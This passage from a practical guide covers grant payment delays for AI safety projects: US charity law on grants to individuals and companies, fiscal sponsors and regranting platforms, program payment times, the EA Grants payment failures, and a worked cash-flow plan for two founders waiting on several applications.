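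The contract and the transfer can delay a grant even when nobody doubts it. The Mott Foundation's *Grant Acceptance and Payments* describes a conventional process. The foundation pays only after it receives a signed acceptance letter, and it generally processes payments every second Tuesday, with wire transfers arriving that Friday. A grantee whose letter arrives at a random time waits about ten days for the money on average, and one whose letter just misses a Tuesday waits 17. Weekly payments would cut the average to six or seven days without removing any safeguard.

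Coefficient pays grants only into a bank account in the legal grantee's name, so founders who have just registered a company may have to wait for a bank to open an account for it.

Funders sometimes have to pause all payments, even for approved grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Important announcement for groups* (2025) says that the charity, which supports student and local groups and now houses EA Funds, would make no payments in June and July 2025 while it separated from its parent organization, though it would keep making decisions on group funding. Groups approved by the end of May had until June 10 to complete due diligence, and any that missed the deadline had to wait until August to be paid. Finishing one day late could therefore delay payment by about seven weeks. The Centre did publish its due diligence questions in advance, which any funder can do with almost no effort.

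### What the law requires

In the United States, the rules depend on both who pays and who receives the money. A public charity typically raises money from many donors, while a private foundation usually gets it from one family or company. Donor-advised funds, like the one SFF uses to pay nonprofits, have their own rules.

| Payer | Grant to an individual | Grant to a company or foreign organization |
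|---|---|---|
| Public charity | Allowed for charitable purposes, with records | Allowed for specific charitable projects, with control and records |
| Private foundation | Needs advance approval of its procedure if the grant is for travel, study or similar purposes | Usually needs "expenditure responsibility" |
| Donor-advised fund | Triggers a 20% tax | Needs a charitable purpose and usually expenditure responsibility |
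| Non-charitable company | These rules don't apply | These rules don't apply |

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, describes a set of duties called expenditure responsibility in *IRC Section 4945(h)*. Before paying, the foundation makes a limited inquiry into the organization's identity, history and managers. An officer of the organization signs a commitment to repay money not spent on the agreed purpose, keep records, send annual reports, and not use the grant for lobbying or elections. The foundation then reports the grant to the IRS. It owes tax on the grant if it fails any of its three basic duties, which cover how the money is used, the grantee's reports, and its own reports to the IRS.

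The depth of the inquiry can vary with the size and purpose of the grant and with what the foundation already knows. A $20,000 grant to a new company doesn't need the same investigation as a $2 million one. For a foreign nonprofit, the main alternative is to show that it is equivalent to a US public charity. This takes more documents at first, but other funders may be able to reuse the result.

A private foundation that gives individuals grants for travel, study or similar purposes needs the IRS to approve its selection procedure in advance, but not each grant. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, the foundation must choose recipients objectively from a broad enough group, and the people choosing must not benefit privately. If the IRS doesn't object within 45 days, the foundation can treat a properly submitted procedure as approved, according to IRS training material.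 Waiting for approval may delay a new foundation's first grants, but it shouldn't slow down later ones. The objectivity requirement could be awkward for a foundation that lets regrantors pay anyone they like, since it would have to show that choosing people from their own networks was objective.

Public charities have more freedom. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 56-304* (1956) allows payments to individuals if the charity records the name, address, amount, purpose, method of selection, and any relationship to its insiders or major donors. Under *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), a charity can also fund organizations that aren't charities, if it limits the money to specific projects that serve its own purposes and keeps control over how they spend it. Most of these records can come from the application and the award letter.

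Charities that neglect grant records can lose their tax-exempt status. The IRS's *Determination Letter 202340019* (2023) revoked the status of an organization that lacked grant applications, award letters and follow-up reports. The organization had also made improper payments to insiders, so the case doesn't show that missing paperwork alone would have been enough.

Donor-advised funds face the strictest limit on paying individuals. Under the U.S. Code (2023), any payment from one to a person is a taxable distribution. The charity that holds the fund owes a tax of 20% of the payment, and a manager who knowingly agreed to it owes 5%, as the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) explains. On a $50,000 grant to a researcher, the charity would owe $10,000 and the manager $2,500. Coefficient, which pays individuals in a median of 22 days, can avoid this tax because it works with several paying organizations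 and can use one that isn't a donor-advised fund.

British law is less prescriptive about procedure. A charity can spend money only on the purposes in its governing document, known as its objects, and its trustees must take reasonable care that grantees do the same. The Centre for Effective Altruism invited applications to EA Grants, its program for individuals and small projects, before discovering that its objects did not allow it to pay for master's or doctoral degrees. It referred some of the applicants seeking money for degrees to Open Philanthropy. Checking its objects before opening the call would have saved these applicants from applying to a program that could not fund them.

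### Four ways to pay sooner

A project without its own legal entity can use a fiscal sponsor, which signs the contract and pays the project's bills. The funder then only has to check an established charity. Sponsors commonly keep 5 to 10% of the money, or $5,000 to $10,000 of a $100,000 grant. The sponsor also has to decide whether the project fits its own purposes and negotiate an agreement, which can easily take several weeks. AI safety sponsors don't seem to publish reliable setup times.

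Founders also give up some independence, because a sponsor can't just pass the money along. In *Determination Letter 201511033* (2015), the IRS faulted a charity partly for acting as a conduit for money it sent abroad, without enough control over it. A sponsor that takes this seriously will sometimes refuse an expense the founders think is reasonable.

Lightcone Commons offers to arrange sponsorship for individuals whose work qualifies as charitable, so they don't have to find a sponsor before applying, as they would with SFF. Its 3% platform fee covers payment services, and the funder pays the fee on top of the grant.

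Payment through a regranting platform can be even quicker, because donors have usually paid in advance. A Manifund regrantor who promises $30,000 already has it in their budget, and Manifund has a routine for checking and paying recipients. It asks large donors to add 5% for its operating costs. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that a pooled fund's shared system for due diligence, payments and reporting makes each additional grant cheaper to process.

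A donor-advised fund is quick mainly when the recipient is a charity it has paid before. Endaoment, which runs such funds, typically processes grants to past recipients within 48 hours but may take up to two weeks for a new one. Another provider's help page, *How long will it take for the charity to receive my donation*, gives an average of 10 to 14 days. A donor who wants to support individual researchers can give to a charitable platform or sponsor first, as long as that charity makes the final choice. If the gift arrives before anyone applies, this extra step doesn't delay the researchers' money.

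The last option is to pay through a company that isn't a charity. Lightcone Commons has one that can sign contracts with for-profits and other recipients outside the charitable sector, and SFF uses a related corporation in the same way. These payments avoid the charity rules, but the donor usually gets no tax deduction. For someone who would have saved 35 cents in tax on each dollar, a $100,000 grant costs $35,000 more after tax, far more than a fiscal sponsor's fee. This option makes sense mainly for work that a charity can't support.

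Funding a for-profit doesn't always require such a company. Open Philanthropy was willing to consider restricted grants for projects inside for-profit companies, and *Find funding fast* points out that US charities can buy services from companies or invest in them.

### What programs promise after a yes

Most of the available payment times are promises or expectations. Only Coefficient's are measured medians.

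| Program | Time from yes to money | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrants | Under a week | What it can do "when needed" |
| BlueDot Incubator Week | Within two weeks | Offer to teams whose pitch BlueDot backs |
| Coefficient, individuals and US nonprofits | 22 days | Median for 2024 |
| Lightcone Commons | About a month, or longer abroad | Expectation at launch; funders have two months |
| Coefficient, foreign nonprofits | 40 days | Median for 2024 |
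| BlueDot Rapid Grants | No general figure | Acceptance email gives the timing |

The five-day average for BlueDot's Rapid Grants covers only the decision, not the claim and checks that follow. Grantees may receive slightly less than the stated amount because of transfer fees and exchange costs.

BlueDot's *Incubator Week* describes a five-day program in San Francisco, mainly for pairs of potential founders. Teams that win its backing can get up to $200,000 within two weeks, whether they plan a nonprofit or a company. BlueDot spends five days with participants before deciding, so it should need fewer checks on who they are. But participants can arrive without an idea or a legal entity, and it isn't clear how often teams receive the money within two weeks.

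Lightcone Commons bars funders from all future rounds if they miss its two-month payment deadline, and tries to find replacements. The ban strongly deters donors who want to keep using the platform, but a grantee whose funder misses the deadline may still be without the money in the third month. Under the original schedule, somebody who applied on the August deadline would get a decision in 61 days and could wait another 61 for the money without any funder missing the payment deadline.

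If Habryka does cut the average decision time to two or three weeks, payment could become the longer part of the wait. Funders could avoid this delay by depositing their money with the platform's nonprofit before the round closes. Some would object because they can currently withdraw until the round ends, but the platform could return any money they decided not to give.

### When approved grants went unpaid

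EA Grants is the clearest case of a program that could choose grantees but not reliably pay them. In its first round, in 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism received 722 applications and chose 22 people to fund, with about £370,000 to distribute. Staff had spent around 740 hours on the program, or 34 per grantee. The remaining work looked small. They expected to spend another 100 hours on the grantees, or less than five each, mostly to arrange mentors and comply with financial rules.

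*Update on CEA's EA Grants Program* (Ross, 2019) describes problems with the program, which Ross took over in December 2018. Until then, staff with other jobs had managed it part-time. They had sometimes promised grants verbally without fully recording them, and the program had no well-organized list of applicants, decisions or outstanding commitments. At least one person waited about a year to be paid after being promised a grant. Ross knew of cases where late payments had contributed to serious financial or career difficulties.

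The review first gave the longest delay as six months. Ross corrected it after learning of the longer case, and thought there might be others. A funder in that position doesn't know everyone it has kept waiting, so it can't apologize to them all.

Ross consolidated the records and worked with the operations team on payments, and by late 2019 the program routinely paid within a month of having correct bank details. This is the program's own account, but it is fairly credible because the program also admits to significant harm. The improvement didn't require quicker judgments about projects. A spreadsheet with the date of each promise, the next step and the person responsible would probably have prevented the worst cases.

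In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one Long-Term Future Fund manager admitted to having gradually limited which grants to consider because of the Centre for Effective Altruism's operational constraints. These constraints affected the fund's legally risky grants to individuals, for-profits and policy-related projects.

This kind of friction wouldn't show up in payment statistics. If a manager avoids a promising company because the paperwork would be painful, the company gets a quick refusal and the fund's average decision time may even improve. A funder could find these cases by recording which projects it refused for legal or administrative reasons. If there were many, it could hire a lawyer or pass those projects to a funder with a suitable company.

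The manager considered the Centre's caution reasonable and described leaving as a matter of preference. The Transformative AI Fund can still make the same kinds of grants, and EA Funds is working on better processes for them.

### Which checks can wait

A fast program should still confirm the recipient's identity, the owner of the bank account and the legal route for the grant, and check for sanctions, before it pays. A funder that is a charity also needs a note on the charitable purpose, a declaration of conflicts and a signed agreement on how the grantee will use the money. Where expenditure responsibility applies, the funder must also complete the inquiry and get the written commitment before paying. For a small domestic grant, all of this could fit on two pages.

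Reports and receipts can follow payment. BlueDot asks for a short completion report within 60 days after the work or the grant period ends. By default, Coefficient requires formal written reports only if the law or a funding partner requires them. A detailed budget can usually wait too when the grant is a few thousand dollars for living costs. An organization can also get tax-exempt status after payment if the payer can lawfully fund it without that status.

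Extra fraud checks can cost more than they save. If one in 200 recipients of a $3,200 grant is a fraud, the expected loss is $16 per grant, which is less than the cost of an extra hour of checking. But the basic legal checks are needed even for small payments, because a sanctions violation or the loss of charitable status can do far more damage than losing the grant money.

Funders can also start these checks with finalists before the decision. If 40% of finalists get grants and the questions take half an hour, finalists spend a total of 75 minutes on them for each grant awarded, which is worth it to avoid a week of emails after approval. Asking every applicant would waste much more time, especially where fewer than one in ten succeeds.

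If the founders haven't yet set up an organization, a charity could split the grant. It could first pay them as individuals for two or three months of charitable work, then send the rest once the organization legally exists and has a bank account. At Coefficient's speeds, the first payment would arrive in about three weeks, while the checks on a new foreign nonprofit might take up to three months.

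## How a founder can plan around the wait

Founders can't do much to speed up a funder's checks, but they can apply early enough for the money to arrive before their savings run out. For example, two hypothetical founders have $40,000 between them, no income, and living costs of $10,000 a month. Their project needs $150,000 for its first year, including those living costs, or $12,500 a month. They are ready to apply on Monday, February 1, 2027.

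### Counting back from the last day of savings

The founders' savings last until May 31. If they plan to receive the grant that day, a one-day delay leaves them unable to pay rent. To keep one month in reserve, they need the money by April 30.

Suppose payment takes six weeks after approval, which is plausible for a new project that still needs a bank account or a fiscal sponsor. The founders then need approval by March 19, and if the funder takes four weeks to decide, they need to apply by February 19. If the decision and the payment both take 50% longer than expected, they need to apply by January 15.

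Founders who start living on four months of savings on January 1 will run out of money on April 30. If a grant round takes 60 days to decide and another 30 to pay, they need to apply by January 30. If both steps take 50% longer, they need to apply by December 16, before they start using their savings. They would therefore do better to apply while they still have salaries.

### Applying to fast and slow funders on the same day

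On February 1 the founders apply to BlueDot for a $15,000 Rapid Grant and a $150,000 Seed Grant. They also ask for $150,000 in a larger round that closes the same day. That round follows the terms *Lightcone Commons* announced in July 2026, although the platform now plans quicker rounds. BlueDot doesn't publish general payment times, so the table uses assumed times of three weeks for the Rapid Grant and six for the Seed Grant.

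| Application | Decision on time | Money on time | Decision 50% late | Money 50% late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 Rapid Grant | February 6 | February 27 | February 9 | March 12 |
| $150,000 Seed Grant | March 1 | April 12 | March 15 | May 17 |
| $150,000 from the larger round | April 2 | May 2 | May 2 | June 16 |

Many founders approach one funder at a time. *Apply for funding in parallel not serial*, a short note by a grant reviewer, describes applicants who say they will apply elsewhere if they are refused. The reviewer considers this a bad answer because the applicants could already have applied elsewhere. The reviewer made the same mistake when raising money for Mox, a coworking space in San Francisco. They mistook Open Philanthropy's interest for a commitment and stopped fundraising while it considered a grant, and after months it declined.

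If the two founders wait for the Seed Grant decision before applying to the larger round, they miss the February 1 deadline. With rounds every three months, the money would come on July 30 instead of May 2. With monthly rounds on the same terms, it would come on May 30, one day before their savings run out.

Applying in parallel still doesn't make success likely. If the Seed Grant and the round each have a 25% chance and the decisions are independent, the founders have a 44% chance of getting at least one. In *A Fundraising Survival Guide*, the investor Paul Graham advises startup founders to keep their expectations low, because disappointment destroys their morale. For these founders, that also means having a plan for the 56% chance that they get neither large grant.

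The outcomes of the two BlueDot applications probably aren't independent either, since BlueDot is likely to refuse both if it dislikes the project. A fourth application to Manifund's Falcon Fund, which also aims to decide quickly, would be better than another small one to BlueDot.

The founders could also apply to SFF, mainly for a Speculation Grant. SFF accepts applications when no round is open and says applying early improves the chances of a Speculation Grant. Its main round would be too slow for them. If the 2027 round keeps the 2026 dates, results will come 241 days after February 1, four months after their savings run out.

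### Cash month by month

The next table shows how much money the founders have from savings and grants at the end of each month, ignoring taxes. In the first two cases, both BlueDot applications succeed and the founders withdraw from the round. In the other two, BlueDot rejects both applications and the round pays the full $150,000.

The founders budget $10,000 of the Rapid Grant for a month of living costs, which BlueDot allows, and $5,000 for a pilot in the month after the money arrives. In the month after they receive the $150,000, they start spending $12,500 a month.

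| End of | All on time | All 50% late | Fast applications fail, round on time | Fast applications fail, round 50% late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | $45,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| March | $30,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| April | $170,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| May | $157,500 | $160,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| June | $145,000 | $147,500 | $137,500 | $140,000, after two weeks with nothing |

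The founders can survive either a delay or the failure of both fast applications, but not the combination. If everything runs late but BlueDot approves their application, they still have about $15,000 when the Seed Grant arrives. If BlueDot refuses and the round is late, they run out of money on May 31 and have to borrow about $5,000 to last until June 16.

The Rapid Grant alone would close that gap. If BlueDot approves it but refuses the Seed Grant, the founders can cover an extra month of living costs, which takes them to June 30, two weeks after the late money from the round arrives. A grant a tenth the size of what they need can keep them working on the project until the large one arrives.

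### Using the small grant to produce evidence

The pilot can also strengthen the larger applications if it produces a result before the funders decide. Even if everything is on time, the Rapid Grant arrives only two days before the Seed Grant decision, so the pilot can help only with the Lightcone Commons round. Applicants can edit their applications to that round after submitting them, but evaluators have to finish before it closes. Manifund lists evaluators' recommendations for the second round as due on December 1, about two weeks before the close. If the founders' round has the same gap, they would have until about March 19 to add a result, less than three weeks after the $15,000 arrives.

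Founders should start a cheaper version of their pilot before they have the money. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* suggests that applicants spend the wait developing their idea, reading more of the literature and running small experiments on free computing. Founders planning a course could teach one session in a borrowed room. If nobody comes back for a second session, they will know the course may have a problem before they spend a year on it.

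Some funders invite founders to apply for larger grants based on early results. Coefficient Giving expects Project Tailwind's smallest grants to last 9 to 18 months, but it tells founders whose idea is going well after three months to apply for the next tier, which offers up to $20 million.

### What saves time

A founder can write one full application covering the plan, budget, team and evidence, then cut it down for each funder. *We're building grantmaking.ai public funding infrastructure* describes a profile that applicants keep up to date and send to funders as a link. If Lightcone Commons imports an application from another platform, the founder should check the copy for outdated dates and budgets.

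They should also warn their references before applying. A reference who is away for two weeks could use up half of a four-week decision period. A short message with the plan, the funders' names and the likely dates is enough.

The founders should start looking for a fiscal sponsor by the day they apply. *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* announces a page on AISafety.com that lists fiscal sponsors. The founders can ask two of them about fees, setup time and whether the project qualifies. They can wait to sign until a grant looks likely, unless the funder requires an agreement first. If this cuts the wait for payment from six weeks to three, the Seed Grant arrives on March 22 instead of April 12.

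A deadline helps if it comes with a reason. In 2023, *Launching Lightspeed Grants* asked applicants who wanted a faster answer to explain briefly why they needed one. Every applicant would like a fast answer, so a reviewer needs a specific reason to move one application up the queue, such as "We lose the venue if we don't pay by March 10." Inventing a deadline is risky, because a funder that later learns it wasn't real will doubt the rest of the application.

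Founders should also name the smallest amount that would be useful. Manifund, which applies for grants as well as making them, waited about five months for $90,000 from SFF, 7.5% of the $1.2 million maximum it had requested. An organization with other income can use a partial grant like that, but two founders who have just left their jobs may not be able to.

In the example, the founders could write that $75,000 would pay for six months and a finished first version, and that with less than $50,000 they would keep the project part-time. The funder can then fund a smaller project that works or refuse. JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support thinks funders should fund a project fully or reject it, because an underfunded project is likely to disappoint them.

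### How to read a delay

If the funder gave a date for its decision, a founder can reasonably follow up two or three working days after a short deadline passes, or a week after a deadline that was months away. If the funder gave only an average, a sensible time to write is after three times that average, which for a Rapid Grant means day 15. Four lines are enough to ask whether the application is still under review, whether anything is missing and when to expect an answer, and to give the date after which the founder would have to take other work.

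A founder should also ask why the decision is late. While AI Safety Support was waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), Hepburn talked to an individual donor who could have funded the organization for a whole year. The donor hesitated, mainly because the LTFF hadn't decided, and assumed that the fund had concerns about the project. In fact, the LTFF was short of money and would already have rejected the application if it had been below the fund's usual bar. Hepburn learned this a few weeks after the conversation, too late to tell the donor.

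A funder's silence may only mean that nobody has read the email. In the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, an applicant said they had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over the next four months without a reply. Someone from the fund apologized for missing the emails and sent an explanation. After one unanswered reminder, founders should try another person at the funder, and a polite public question is a reasonable last resort.

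A founder can usually infer little about the project from a missed decision date. Early silence can be a mildly good sign, because many funders send easy refusals first. Later, the funder's finances may matter more than its opinion of the project. Apart Research, which runs AI safety research events and a lab, expected a renewal from the LTFF because it had outperformed its previous grant. Its application was the second-highest rated of those its evaluator handled, but the fund refused it because it had too little money left for a request that size. Apart had to launch a public appeal, and attributed the late start largely to slow funders. It later advised other organizations to track whether their funders are short of money and to rely less on past results when predicting a decision.

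#### When to stop waiting

The founders should decide when to start looking for paid work on the day they apply, before they become anxious about the answer. Their savings last until May 31 and payment takes six weeks, so a Seed Grant approved after April 19 would arrive too late to prevent a gap. If finding paid work takes two months, they have to start looking by March 31, even if applications are still pending.

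If BlueDot refuses both applications, the project can still continue. One founder could start part-time work in April that pays $5,000 a month. The $20,000 the founders have left at the end of March would then last until the end of July instead of the end of May, so they could wait for the round even if it doesn't pay until June 16. The project would move more slowly, but the founders wouldn't need to borrow.

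Hepburn's rule of withdrawing after a personal deadline ends the uncertainty, which had caused Hepburn a lot of lost sleep. But it gives up a chance of funding that takes no effort to keep. Most founders would do better to plan as if the answer were no, tell the funder about their new start date, and withdraw only when they would no longer accept the money.

### Common mistakes

One or two quick $15,000 grants are well worth the effort, especially if the form takes 15 minutes, but after that the founders' time is better used on a larger request. Raising a whole budget of $150,000 this way would take ten grants, which means 40 applications if one in four succeeds. At five hours per application, plus ten hours of claims and reports for every grant won, this takes 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks of full-time work. There probably aren't 40 suitable programs anyway, and each grant pays only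 for its agreed purpose.

Founders can also adapt their plan to suit the fastest funder. One grantmaker on Lightcone Commons has promised to search the applications for phrases about superintelligence and read every one that uses them. A founder whose project is about superintelligence should use those words. For anyone else, adding them will probably lead to a refusal, or to a grant for work they didn't want to do. A safer approach is to pick a part of the existing plan that suits the quick funder. A good test is whether the founders would still do that part if another funder paid for it.

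The most expensive mistake is to hire someone before the money arrives. In the example where everything runs 50% late, BlueDot approves the Seed Grant on March 15 and pays on May 17. If the founders hire an assistant for $6,000 a month on the day of approval, they have about $2,400 left when the grant arrives. Another week's delay would leave them unable to pay the assistant.

An approved grant may also never be paid. SFF, for example, withdrew a recommendation three days after announcing it. According to a statement Manifund quotes, the company that runs SFF's rounds didn't facilitate some of the grants that evaluators had recommended in 2026. Founders can make a job offer conditional on the grant, with a start date two weeks after the money arrives, as long as the candidate knows this before resigning from another job.

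Even a reliable grant may not provide cash at the start. The UK government's AI Security Institute (2025) announced a research fund that pays monthly in arrears, with payment depending on milestones. Under those terms, a founder with $10,000 left couldn't cover the project's first month if it cost $12,500. Founders should ask about the payment schedule before they apply.

Founders do better to tell each funder about their other applications. Some don't, perhaps because they fear that each funder will expect another to pay. This does happen, as Hepburn's donor shows, but funders talk to each other, and those on Lightcone Commons can see the same applications. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) asked applicants to update their project pages if they received money from elsewhere during the round. SFF subtracts an earlier Speculation Grant from what a round recommends,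 so founders who count both amounts in full will overestimate their budget.

The two founders could tell each funder what they have requested from the others, when they expect answers, and what they would do if they got a second grant. If the Seed Grant and the round both offered $150,000, the founders might ask the round to pay for a second year, or withdraw from it so that the money could go to another project.
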